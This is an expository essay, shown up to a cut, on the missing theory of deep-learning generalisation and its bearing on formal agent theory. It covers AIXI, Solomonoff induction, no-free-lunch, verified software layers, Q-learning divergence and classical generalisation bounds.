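# Why neural networks generalise, and the missing theory of deep learning beneath formal theories of agents

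## Agents, learners and what it means to generalise

In machine learning, generalisation means success on inputs that were not in a system's training data. A program trained on ten thousand labelled photographs is useful only if it also labels new photographs correctly. Neural networks, the systems behind present-day image recognition, translation and chatbots, generalise remarkably well, and nobody can fully explain why. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about finding an explanation, but they grant that the field still has no unified framework and that practitioners train networks by methods found largely through trial and error.

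The lack of an explanation for why neural networks generalise also matters to formal agent theory, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should predict and choose. The theory does not cover how to build such an agent, which depends on algorithms, software, hardware and, in current practice, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). This division of labour is sensible as long as these components produce the behaviour that the theory assumes.

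### An ideal agent

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a formal theory of ideal agents. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of essays on the Alignment Forum, argues that it should be the central paradigm for research on such agents. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), an agent and an environment take turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a perception, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. An agent that knew its environment could work out the consequences of every course of action and take the best. AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a weight.

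The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s on predicting sequences. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it the results of coin flips in place of a program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that coin flips spell out that program. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million ones in a row have a short program and so a high prior probability, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of flips, and their prior probability is tiny. The predicted probability of the next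 symbol is the prior probability of the past followed by that symbol, divided by the prior probability of the past alone. Programs that contradict the data drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their weights.

AIXI uses the same weights for environments. Write q for a program that simulates an environment, π for a policy (a rule that picks an action for every possible history), and V(π, q) for the future reward that π would collect in q. The agent follows the policy

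π* = argmax over π of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(π, q)

where the sum runs over the programs q that reproduce everything the agent has perceived so far. It performs the first action of that policy, receives a perception, discards the programs that got the perception wrong, and calculates again. The formula has no separate term for curiosity. An experiment that would settle which environment is the true one raises expected later reward, so the maximisation favours it when it is worth the cost.

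What makes this more than a definition is a theorem of Solomonoff's about the predictor inside it. Suppose that a source μ generates a sequence of zeros and ones. The source may be random, but some program must be able to compute its probabilities. Then

Σₜ E[(M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + a constant

The left side is the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of a zero, averaged over the sequences the source might produce and summed over all time steps. The right side is finite, and for a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits it is about 347, ignoring the constant. Each step on which the predictor misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps over the infinite future is less than 35,000.

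The proof is short when the source produces one fixed sequence. Let a be the probability that M gave to the symbol that came next. For any a between 0 and 1, (1 − a)² ≤ −½ ln a. Summed over all steps, the right-hand side is −½ times the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. By the chain rule of probability, that product is the prior probability of the entire sequence, which is at least 2^(−K), so the total error is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K.

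*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) stresses that the theorem assumes little beyond a computable source. For example, the later part of the sequence need not resemble the earlier part. However, the theorem bounds the total error but does not determine when the errors occur, and it applies to a predictor that only observes. Hutter uses an example with two worlds to show that nothing comparable holds for an agent that acts. In one world, choosing 1 as the first action brings a reward at every later step and choosing 0 brings nothing for ever; in the other, the results are reversed. Both worlds are very simple, but an agent that does not know which one it is in will get no reward in one of them. AIXI is therefore optimal only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable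 environments under Solomonoff's weights, though another agent may well do better in a particular one.

Nor can anyone run AIXI. Computing M exactly would require knowing what every program outputs, including which programs run forever without producing output, and no procedure can identify all of those. Running more programs for longer gives lower bounds that approach M, but never reveals how large the remaining error is. Hutter's bounded version, which competes only with agents of at most l bits and t steps of computing time per cycle, needs time of the order of t · 2^l, and at l = 100 the factor 2^l already exceeds 10³⁰. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

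Agent theory assumes a component that learns from data, whose total error is finite and small whenever the world is simple. A physical agent needs something in its place, which today is usually a trained neural network. Genewein and colleagues regard the connection between the ideal framework and deep learning in practice as an open problem.

### A learner that runs

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The input is also a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. Most of the parameters are the weights in those sums.

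Training needs a collection of examples (x, y), each an input with the desired output, and a loss L(θ), which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. The average squared difference is a usual choice. Training begins at random parameter values and then repeats one step many times. It draws a small batch B of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, which is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

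θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L_B(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent, and nearly all current training methods are variants of it. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient. It is hard to understand how millions or billions of them interact.

The update rule uses only the training set, so theorists distinguish training error from test error. Training error is the average error on the examples used in training. Test error is the expected error on a fresh example from the same source; statisticians call it risk, and practitioners estimate it on held-out examples. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Low test error requires both a good fit to the training data and a small gap. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has almost no gap but fits the data poorly. A lookup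 table that stores the training examples and guesses on everything else has zero training error, so its gap equals its test error.

A good fit, however, leaves almost everything open. Take three data points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through them, and so does every curve of the form

y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2 whatever the value of c. All these curves have a training error of exactly zero. Between the points and beyond them they have little in common:

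| c | y at x = 0.5 | y at x = 1.5 | y at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 9 |
| −1 | 0.125 | 1.875 | −3 |
| 10 | 4.25 | −2.25 | 63 |

Every row fits the data, so the choice among them depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the data. Most people would pick the straight line because it has the lowest possible degree. Another reasonable preference is for small coefficients. Among all cubic curves through the three points, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients has c = −1/7. At x = 3, this curve gives about 2.14, while the line gives 3.

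The formula for M makes the inductive bias of Solomonoff's predictor explicit, but no one writes down a neural network's inductive bias. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) attribute it to design choices such as architecture, width, depth and regularisation (deliberate penalties on complicated solutions), and to the optimisation algorithm, which may favour some solutions over others.

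### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in several versions in the 1990s, shows that a learner cannot do without bias. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a compact version. It assumes a finite set of inputs and k possible labels, with every assignment of labels to inputs equally likely to be the true one. Every learning algorithm, on every choice of training inputs, then has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on the unseen inputs, the same as blind guessing, because the labels already seen carry no information about the others. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with porridge. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of bowl, and a learner that knows whether six of them are tasty faces four possibilities for the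 remaining two. Whatever it answers, it is wholly right in one of the four, half right in two and wholly wrong in one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly reject the claim that this proves all learning algorithms are equally good. Weighting all labellings equally assumes a world in which nothing can be learned, and Wolpert gave no adequate reason for that assumption. A weaker claim holds without it: any rule that draws conclusions from data alone will do badly in some situation where another rule does well. The success of every such rule therefore depends on the kind of world it is used in.

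An explanation of generalisation must therefore name both an inductive bias and a fact about the data that makes that bias useful. Saying that networks prefer simple functions supplies only the bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) supply both in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, arguing that networks favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity and that real datasets, unlike nearly all conceivable ones, are highly compressible. Solomonoff's bound has the same two parts, with the prior as the bias and a small K(μ) as the fact about the world. Lattimore and Hutter use his prior to escape the no free lunch theorem, but in general they prove only that the expected error falls below one half, possibly by very little. They call this result extremely weak, and good performance requires further conditions on the training data.

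### Three questions under one name

"Why does deep learning work?" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

One question is why training succeeds at all. The loss of a deep network has local minima, plateaus and saddle points, where it falls in some directions and rises in others, so a method that only steps downhill might get stuck. Lavie and colleagues report two partial explanations. In very high dimensions bad local minima seem to be rare, and the randomness of the training batches helps the parameters move away from saddle points. When a network is overparameterised, with more parameters than training examples, its good solutions may also form large connected regions that are easy to find. There are proofs that gradient descent reaches a near-perfect fit in certain overparameterised networks, but networks also do well where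 the conditions of those proofs fail. Even a complete theory of this kind would explain only low training error, which a lookup table can achieve without generalising.

Most of what is called generalisation theory is about why test error is low on new examples from the same source as the training data. The inductive bias and the structure of the data are relevant to this question. It is easy to forget that the question assumes the source stays the same.

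How a network behaves on inputs from a different distribution than its training data is a separate problem. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, counts this distribution shift among the problems that do not reduce to the classical trio of approximation, optimisation and generalisation. Lattimore and Hutter show why with an example that involves no neural network. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label of each string is its first bit. An idealised learner always adopts the simplest labelling consistent with what it has seen. If it sees a random half of the strings, it will very probably find the rule. If it sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, it will label every string 0 and get the other eight wrong. (With so few strings, the choice of universal computer can change the result, but with more than a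 thousand it hardly matters.) The learner fails on those eight even though it fits its training data perfectly, still prefers simplicity, and would make no errors on new draws from the strings it saw.

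## Which layers beneath agent theory have a theory of their own

If every layer of a working system below the abstract theory of AI, except deep learning, is mostly unproblematic, that would justify the division of labour between agent theory and engineering.

Different authors argue for different parts of this claim. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations (the attempt to define in general terms what an agent is), argues for the part about computers. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he compares his field to computer science. Once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without going back to physical machines, because computation does not depend on what the computer is made of. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have reached those results by thought alone, even though Archimedes could observe people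 doing calculations.

*AI alignment at which abstraction level*, an essay by a specialist in formal verification (writing machine-checked proofs that a program meets its specification), supports the part of the claim about AI. It argues that rigorous proofs about complex AI systems do not exist, because the systems either do not exist yet or are "diabolically unstructured" as far as anyone now understands them. But the essay contradicts the part about ordinary software, putting the probability that a complex system is incorrect near 100% unless someone has formally verified it. Whether software counts as "mostly unproblematic" therefore depends on what the phrase means.

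### Three tests

For the purposes of this claim, a layer has a solid theory if it has three things. The first is a specification, which describes behaviour that the layer above can rely on regardless of how the layer works internally. The second is a failure bound, which limits how often the behaviour departs from the specification. The third is a set of composition rules for deriving a guarantee for the whole from the guarantees of its parts.

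The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which cryptographic software uses to generate keys, passes all three. Its specification is simple: given a whole number, answer "prime" or "composite". It never errs on a prime. On a composite number, one round errs with probability at most 1/4. Each round draws fresh random numbers, so the probability that 40 rounds all err is at most 4^(−40), which is less than 10^(−24). If a program runs the 40-round test a million times, the probability of any mistake is below 10^(−18), because the chance that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. These bounds hold for every input, even one an attacker chose, because the randomness comes from the algorithm, not the input.

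### From computability to planning

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a draft essay, lists four levels at which one can define computation. The top level covers anything a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can produce. The second consists of the complexity classes, which sort problems by the time or memory they need. The third covers what our universe allows anyone to compute, and the fourth covers what a particular device made of chips or neurons does. Each level narrows the one above without making it false.

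The theory of computability, the top level, rests on mathematical proof. Turing machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus are defined very differently but give the same class of computable functions, and composing two computable functions always gives another. The Church–Turing thesis, that this class covers everything a mechanical procedure could compute, is not a theorem, but nobody has found a counterexample since the 1930s. Computability theory can also prove that something is impossible, which is how Hutter and others know that no one can run AIXI.

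Complexity theory is less secure, because many of its important lower bounds are unproven. The essay cites the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which says that the tractable problems in our universe are those in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The definition handles composition well, since a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. Theorists have proved that some problems require exponential time, but they have not proved that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, or even from PSPACE, the seemingly much larger class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This matters for agents because Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps, when the planner sees only part of the situation,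 is as hard as anything in PSPACE. Almost every expert believes that no fast general method exists for such planning, but nobody has proved it.

Like deep learning, programs that solve the satisfiability problem work better than anyone can explain. Given a logical formula, they look for values of its variables that make it true. Every known method takes exponential time on some formulas, yet modern solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, and no accepted theory predicts which formulas they will solve quickly. An important difference from deep learning is that users can check a solver's answers without understanding why it is fast. They can substitute a proposed solution into the formula, and when a solver reports that no solution exists, it can print a proof for a separate program to check.

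Approximate planning is a more serious exception. An agent with ten actions and a horizon of twenty steps has 10²⁰ fixed sequences of actions to compare, before counting plans that react to what it observes, so practical planners sample. A common method, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates many possible futures and spends more simulations on the actions that have done well so far. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that one standard version finds the best action if the number of simulations grows without limit. Other researchers then constructed games in which it needs an astronomically large number. The method therefore has a specification that holds in the limit, but no useful failure bound for the number of simulations a real system can run. An agent theorist who writes "argmax" relies on this layer as heavily as on the learner, so the claim should name it as a second exception.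 Planning failures do have a known form, because if an exact simulator is available, one can at least construct the games that mislead the search and see why they do.

### Software, processors and physics

CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues built it together with a machine-checked proof that, if a program has a well-defined meaning in C and the compiler produces output, the output behaves as that meaning allows. Ordinary compilers have no such proof. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported feeding randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning, but in CompCert they found such errors only in the parts that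 the proof did not yet cover.

In 2009, the seL4 team completed a proof of the same kind for their operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's memory and decides which other programs run when. They proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C can do only what an abstract specification permits, which rules out crashes and many kinds of security holes. The work took about 20 person-years, and the original proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

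Engineers call such assumptions part of the trusted base, which *AI alignment at which abstraction level* defines as all the code in which a bug could lead someone to accept a wrong program. Composing proofs shrinks the trusted base. Someone who proves a program correct relative to the rules of C has to trust a long and intricate account of those rules. If the compiler is also proved correct, that account is an assumption of one proof and a conclusion of the other, so it drops out of the final statement. This happens in one of the author's own projects, which also verifies the hardware. The essay gives a similar reason for valuing memory safety, which prevents one piece of a program from overwriting another's data and so lets engineers specify and prove modules separately. Otherwise, a specification with N concerns may require a proof about every pair, which means 190 proofs for 20 concerns.

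Calling software "mostly unproblematic" is defensible if it means only that people know what a guarantee of correctness would look like for a compiler or a kernel, and that a few teams have obtained one. It cannot mean that programs mostly work as intended, because nearly all software, including the software that trains neural networks, has no proof of correctness.

Processor manuals specify what each instruction does. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits behaviour the manuals leave out. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and execute them early. When the guess is wrong they discard the results, but the early execution still affects how long later memory accesses take, and a hostile program can work out secrets from those delays. The chips had followed their manuals, which did not cover timing. No proof about a program running on them,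 including seL4's, could have ruled out the attack if it assumed only what the manuals contained.

Processors also make mistakes. Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that they find a few faulty cores per several thousand machines, which occasionally compute a wrong result without reporting an error. In the same year, engineers at Facebook traced a loss of files to a core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0, when the right answer is 156. These errors are a nuisance in large data centres, but engineers know how to reduce them. If three processors do the same calculation, each fails independently with probability p, and a reliable circuit takes the majority answer, the result is wrong with probability at most 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, that is about 3 in a million. John von Neumann worked out in the 1950s how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts in a similar way. The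 method does not carry over to trained networks, because three copies of one network make identical mistakes, and networks trained separately on the same data often err on the same inputs.

The layer below the processor is physics. A digital circuit treats any voltage under one threshold as a zero and any voltage over a second, higher threshold as a one. Each gate outputs a clean signal, so small disturbances disappear at every stage instead of adding up. Chip designers need good models of semiconductors to set those thresholds, but not a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists still lack. A layer can therefore be reliable even if nobody fully understands what lies beneath it, as long as disturbances from below stay within a known range.

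### The top layer

Many of the people who work on abstract agent theory disagree with the claim's assumption that the theory is finished and needs only to be implemented. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, an overview of the subject on a forum where much of this work appears, opens with the "fundamental confusions" about intelligent agents that remain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the complicated engineering problem of building an agent that learns and pursues goals in the physical world from the prior problem of saying what building one would mean. Its example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so one can describe the game as a function from button presses to pixels, with Alexei safely outside it. AIXI relates to its environment in the same way, but a robot does not, because its computer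 is part of the world and other parts of the world can heat, copy or rewrite it.

Cole Wyeth, a researcher who works on AIXI, distinguishes three kinds of theory that people often conflate. An action theory is about choosing the best action. A policy theory is about choosing the best rule for acting when the environment may be able to read the rule. An agent theory, in his narrow sense, is about the best way to physically build an agent, given limited computing power and every other constraint.

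An action theory and a policy theory can give different recommendations. In one example, a buyer sends a program to bid for an object that is worth 10 to her and nothing to the seller, and the seller reads the program before naming a price. Once the seller has named a price, the best action is to accept anything below 10, so an action theory recommends accepting. But the seller will charge a program that does this just under 10, while a program that refuses any price above 2 will get the object for 2. A policy theory therefore recommends the second program. Agent theory in the narrow sense adds further questions, such as whether the program fits in the machine's memory.

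Wyeth thinks action theory has plenty of practical uses, since game-playing programs and much of robotics rest on restricted forms of it, but he knows of none for policy theory. In the most extreme version of agent theory, the agent is a string of bits on a computer's tape, and the problem is to find the best way to set them. Wyeth sees no reason to expect the best setting to be the same for different types of computer.

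It makes sense to ask whether the layers beneath an action theory such as AIXI provide what the theory assumes. An agent theory in the narrow sense has no layers beneath it, because its subject includes memory limits, faulty cores and the quirks of the learning algorithm. If the learner is a neural network, agent theory is itself incomplete without a theory of deep learning.

It is also possible that no general theory of agents exists. The Kantian essay considers this possibility and complains that none of the field's progress makes the goal feel closer. In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 calls the demand for "empirical grounding" a "meaningless valley of compromise". Fernand0 argues that if a self-contained theory of agency is possible, experiments can apply it but not improve it, just as building computers adds nothing to the theory of computability. If such a theory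 is impossible, researchers should run their experiments on some better-defined subject. This argument doesn't address how people find the right concepts, and Altair's remark about Archimedes suggests that experience with real machines helps.

### Where the gap lies

A trained network is an ordinary object at all four levels of the Kantian essay. The function it computes is computable, the time it takes on an input is modest and predictable, and standard chips do the arithmetic. Anyone who has the parameters can reproduce every intermediate number. (Rounding complicates this slightly. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1, so results can depend on the order in which a chip adds things up. But the rules of rounding are public too.)

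The gap is in the step from training to behaviour. A training procedure A takes training data S and random numbers r, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and computes the trained parameters θ = A(S, r). The trained network then computes an output f(x; θ) for each input x. Anyone with enough hardware can run both steps, but nobody has a theorem that derives a reliable and useful statement about f(x; θ) on inputs outside S from a description of A and S, without running anything.

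Software engineers would respond by verifying the finished product, and for some networks this works. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property concerned what the network may advise when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They could prove it because they could write it down, but people use machine learning largely for tasks where no one can write down what the network should do. No one has a formula for which grids of pixels show a cat, and if someone did, there would be little need to train a network to find cats. A bigger computer or a better proof tool would not supply this missing specification.

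The remaining option is a statistical specification, an upper limit on the test error. A network can meet this limit, and engineers can check that it does. If they test it on 10,000 fresh examples, the measured error rate will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. But this measurement applies only to one trained network, so engineers would have to repeat it after the next training run, and it doesn't explain why the network does well. The error rate is also an average over inputs, whereas the primality test's guarantee holds for every input.

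Composition is the hardest case. Suppose that a network errs on 1% of its inputs and a system applies it 100 times in a row, each time to the previous output. Adding the failure probabilities, as one can for the primality test, gives an uninformative upper limit of 100% on the chance of at least one error. If the errors were independent, about 37% of the runs would be free of mistakes. Even that figure is unjustified, because after the first step the inputs are the network's own outputs rather than samples from the source on which the 1% was measured.

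The layers of a conventional computer also stay fixed while the layers above them change. A compiler, for example, does not alter its behaviour to suit the program. *Meat Meets Machine* (2024) describes a system in which a lower layer adapts and information passes in both directions, so that the lower layer shapes what the higher one learns and the resulting behaviour constrains the lower one. A network inside an agent is closer to this than to a compiler, because the agent's choices determine what data the network will meet, and the data change the network. Treating the network as a component with a fixed error rate ignores the agent's effect on it.

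### A guarantee that disappears

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, contains a simple case in which a real guarantee disappears as soon as the learner starts to generalise. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and each action a. The entry is an estimate of the total future reward after taking that action in that state, where a reward that comes k steps later counts γᵏ times its face value, for a discount γ below 1. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the program changes a single entry:

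Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α determines how far the entry moves towards its target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The program must also keep trying every action in every state, and its step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n on the n-th visit. The proof relies on errors shrinking by the factor γ. If the largest error in the table is 10 and γ = 0.9, the targets are wrong by at most 9 on average, because the reward is observed and only the discounted part contains an estimate. As the entries move towards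 their targets, the largest error falls towards 9, then towards 8.1, and so on down to zero.

When a program stores its values in a table, learning about one state doesn't change the entry for any other. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, too many to learn one at a time. Practical systems therefore compute the values from a smaller set of shared parameters, so that experience in one state affects the estimates for others.

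The simplest case has two states, A and B, and one weight w. The program estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w. There is only one action in each state, the step from A to B brings no reward, B leads to the end of the episode, and that brings no reward either. The true values are both zero, and w = 0 represents them perfectly. Now let the program update repeatedly on the step from A to B alone. The target for A is γ · 2w, so each update gives

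w ← w + α · (2γw − w) = w · [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 1.08. Starting from w = 1, the weight is about 2,200 after a hundred updates, and it keeps growing without limit. A smaller step size only slows the growth, since the factor exceeds 1 whenever γ is above one half. Each update raises the estimate for A towards its target, but the same weight determines the target, which rises faster than the estimate. With a table, repeating the same update would have moved the entry for A to 0.9 times the entry for B, where it would have stopped.

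Whether w converges depends on how often the program updates from each step. An update on the step from B to the end multiplies w by 1 − 4α, which is 0.6. If the program alternates between the two steps, as it would by running through episodes in order, each pair of updates multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 ≈ 0.65, and w goes to zero, the correct value. It still shrinks with six updates from A for every one from B, but diverges with seven. The environment, the formula for the values and the learning rule are the same in all these cases.

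Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that a close relative of Q-learning converges with linear approximation, where the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. The proof assumes that the algorithm evaluates one fixed policy and meets the states as often as that policy visits them. Q-learning normally learns about one policy while following another, and then the theorem does not apply. This guarantee is therefore already lost with linear functions, so deep learning is not solely responsible.

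No general convergence theorem exists for deep networks. The positive results cover special cases, chiefly extremely wide networks whose parameters barely move during training. Practitioners rely on stabilising tricks. DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, for example, computed its targets from an old copy of the network that it refreshed only occasionally. In the example with A and B, holding the target still for ten updates at a time makes w grow by a factor of 1.52 over those ten updates instead of 2.16, which delays the divergence but does not prevent it. Yet the Atari system learned to play many games well. When Hado van Hasselt and colleagues tested many variants of it in 2018, they found that values rarely grew without limit, although in some variants the estimates often exceeded the largest total reward possible in the games. Theory allows divergence, and no theorem explains why it was rare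 in these experiments.

### Steam engines

One might object that the missing theory of deep learning is a normal stage in the history of a technology and no reason to worry about the layers above, since engineering has often come before theory. Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of what limits such engines in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics took shape around 1850, by which time steam had transformed mining, factories and transport. In computing, George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947 for planning the use of resources. It was fast in practice, but theorists later showed that it could take exponential time, and a convincing explanation of why it usually does not came only in 2001.

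People can build useful networks without a theory, as the networks in daily use show, but the claim about layers needs more than usefulness. A mine owner did not need a general theory of pumping, because he could watch his engine and repair it when it broke. An agent theorist who puts "a good predictor" into a theorem relies on its behaviour in situations that nobody has watched. That kind of reasoning needs a result like Carnot's, which holds for engines of any design. An engine working between an absolute temperature T₁ and a lower one T₂ can turn at most the fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, which is about 28% between 150 °C and 30 °C. Before Carnot, engineers could measure any engine they had built, but they could not tell how much better the next one might be.

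The history of steam also supports a better objection than the one about dates, which is that networks may need good safety margins more than they need a deep theory. Thermodynamics did not stop boilers from exploding. The boilers of the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi in 1865, more than forty years after Carnot's book, and killed over a thousand people. Boilers eventually became safe mostly through standards for materials, safety valves and routine inspection, including tests at well above the working pressure. But the pressure test works because a boiler that holds at a higher pressure can be expected to hold at a lower one. Nobody knows which quantity to push beyond its normal range when testing a trained network, so that a network that passes can be expected to work under all milder conditions.

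## Bounds on the gap between training error and test error

Statistical learning theory tries to guarantee a limit on a trained network's test error. In a typical result, the test error is, with high probability, at most the training error plus a penalty that depends on the number of training examples and on some measure of complexity. Anyone can measure the training error, so a small, computable penalty would give a useful upper limit on the network's error on new examples from the same source. For large networks, the classical penalties are far too large to give a useful limit. Much of the research since 2016 has looked for a measure of complexity that is small for the networks that generalise.

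### From one hypothesis to many

A hypothesis h is a function that a learner might choose, such as a network with particular parameter values. Write R(h) for its test error and R̂(h) for its error on n training examples, each an independent draw from the source. Suppose someone fixes h before seeing the examples. Each example is then like a toss of a biased coin that shows "error" with probability R(h), and R̂(h) is the fraction of tosses that show it. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that such a fraction rarely falls far below its expected value:

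P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

With 50,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, t is about 0.0055, so the test error would be at most about half a percentage point above the training error.

This inequality does not apply to a trained network, because the learner used those same examples to choose the network. If 1,000 students answer 100 true-or-false questions by tossing coins, each has a true error rate of 50%, but the luckiest will probably get only about 34 wrong. For the same reason, when a learner picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error out of many, that training error tends to understate the true error.

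The union bound, which adds up the separate chances of failure as in the primality test, corrects for the selection. If the learner chooses from a finite class H with |H| members, the probability that any of them has a gap of t or more is therefore at most |H| · e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives a statement that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every h in H at once:

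R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

In the student example with δ = 0.05, the penalty is 22 percentage points, and the luckiest student's actual gap is about 16. The guarantee covers every member of the class, so it covers the one the learner chooses, whatever method the learner uses.

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, but for neural networks even the logarithm is enormous. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is √(22,180,000 / 100,000) ≈ 14.9, or 1,490%, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

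### Infinite classes

Counting hypotheses is impossible when the parameters are real numbers. Around 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this by counting the different ways the hypotheses can label a finite sample. For example, each interval on a line can be a hypothesis that labels the points inside it positive and the rest negative. There are infinitely many intervals, but they produce only n(n + 1)/2 + 1 different labellings of n points, because moving an endpoint within the gap between two neighbouring points doesn't change any labels.

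Test error depends on all possible inputs, so the proof introduces a second, imaginary sample of the same size as the training sample. A hypothesis whose training error is far below its test error would probably do much worse on the second sample than on the first. The proof therefore only needs to compare the two samples, on which the class has finitely many behaviours. For intervals and 50,000 examples, a standard version of the resulting bound has a penalty of about 6.5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

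The VC dimension of a class is the size d of the largest set of points that the class can shatter, or label in all 2^d ways. Intervals have VC dimension 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three points but not the middle one. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (en/d)^d labellings of n points when n ≥ d. Up to constants, d · ln(n/d) then replaces ln|H| in the penalty.

VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. The functions that return the sign of sin(ωx), for example, have one parameter, ω, and infinite VC dimension. For common kinds of neural network, VC dimension is larger than the number of weights. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, cite upper and lower bounds that are both close to P · L · log P for P weights in L layers. For the networks they trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, this estimate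 lies between 9 × 10⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁰.

Rademacher complexity is a finer measure because it uses the actual training inputs. Give each input xᵢ a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, and find the hypothesis that matches the signs best:

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The expectation is over the random signs. If hypotheses output +1 or −1, a class with a single member scores 0, and a class that can produce every labelling scores 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

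R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad(H) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The last term is about 0.02 for 50,000 examples, so the bound is useful whenever the class is bad at fitting random signs.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether real networks are bad at fitting noise. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the settings. The results below are for training without explicit regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and the other two networks are fully connected.

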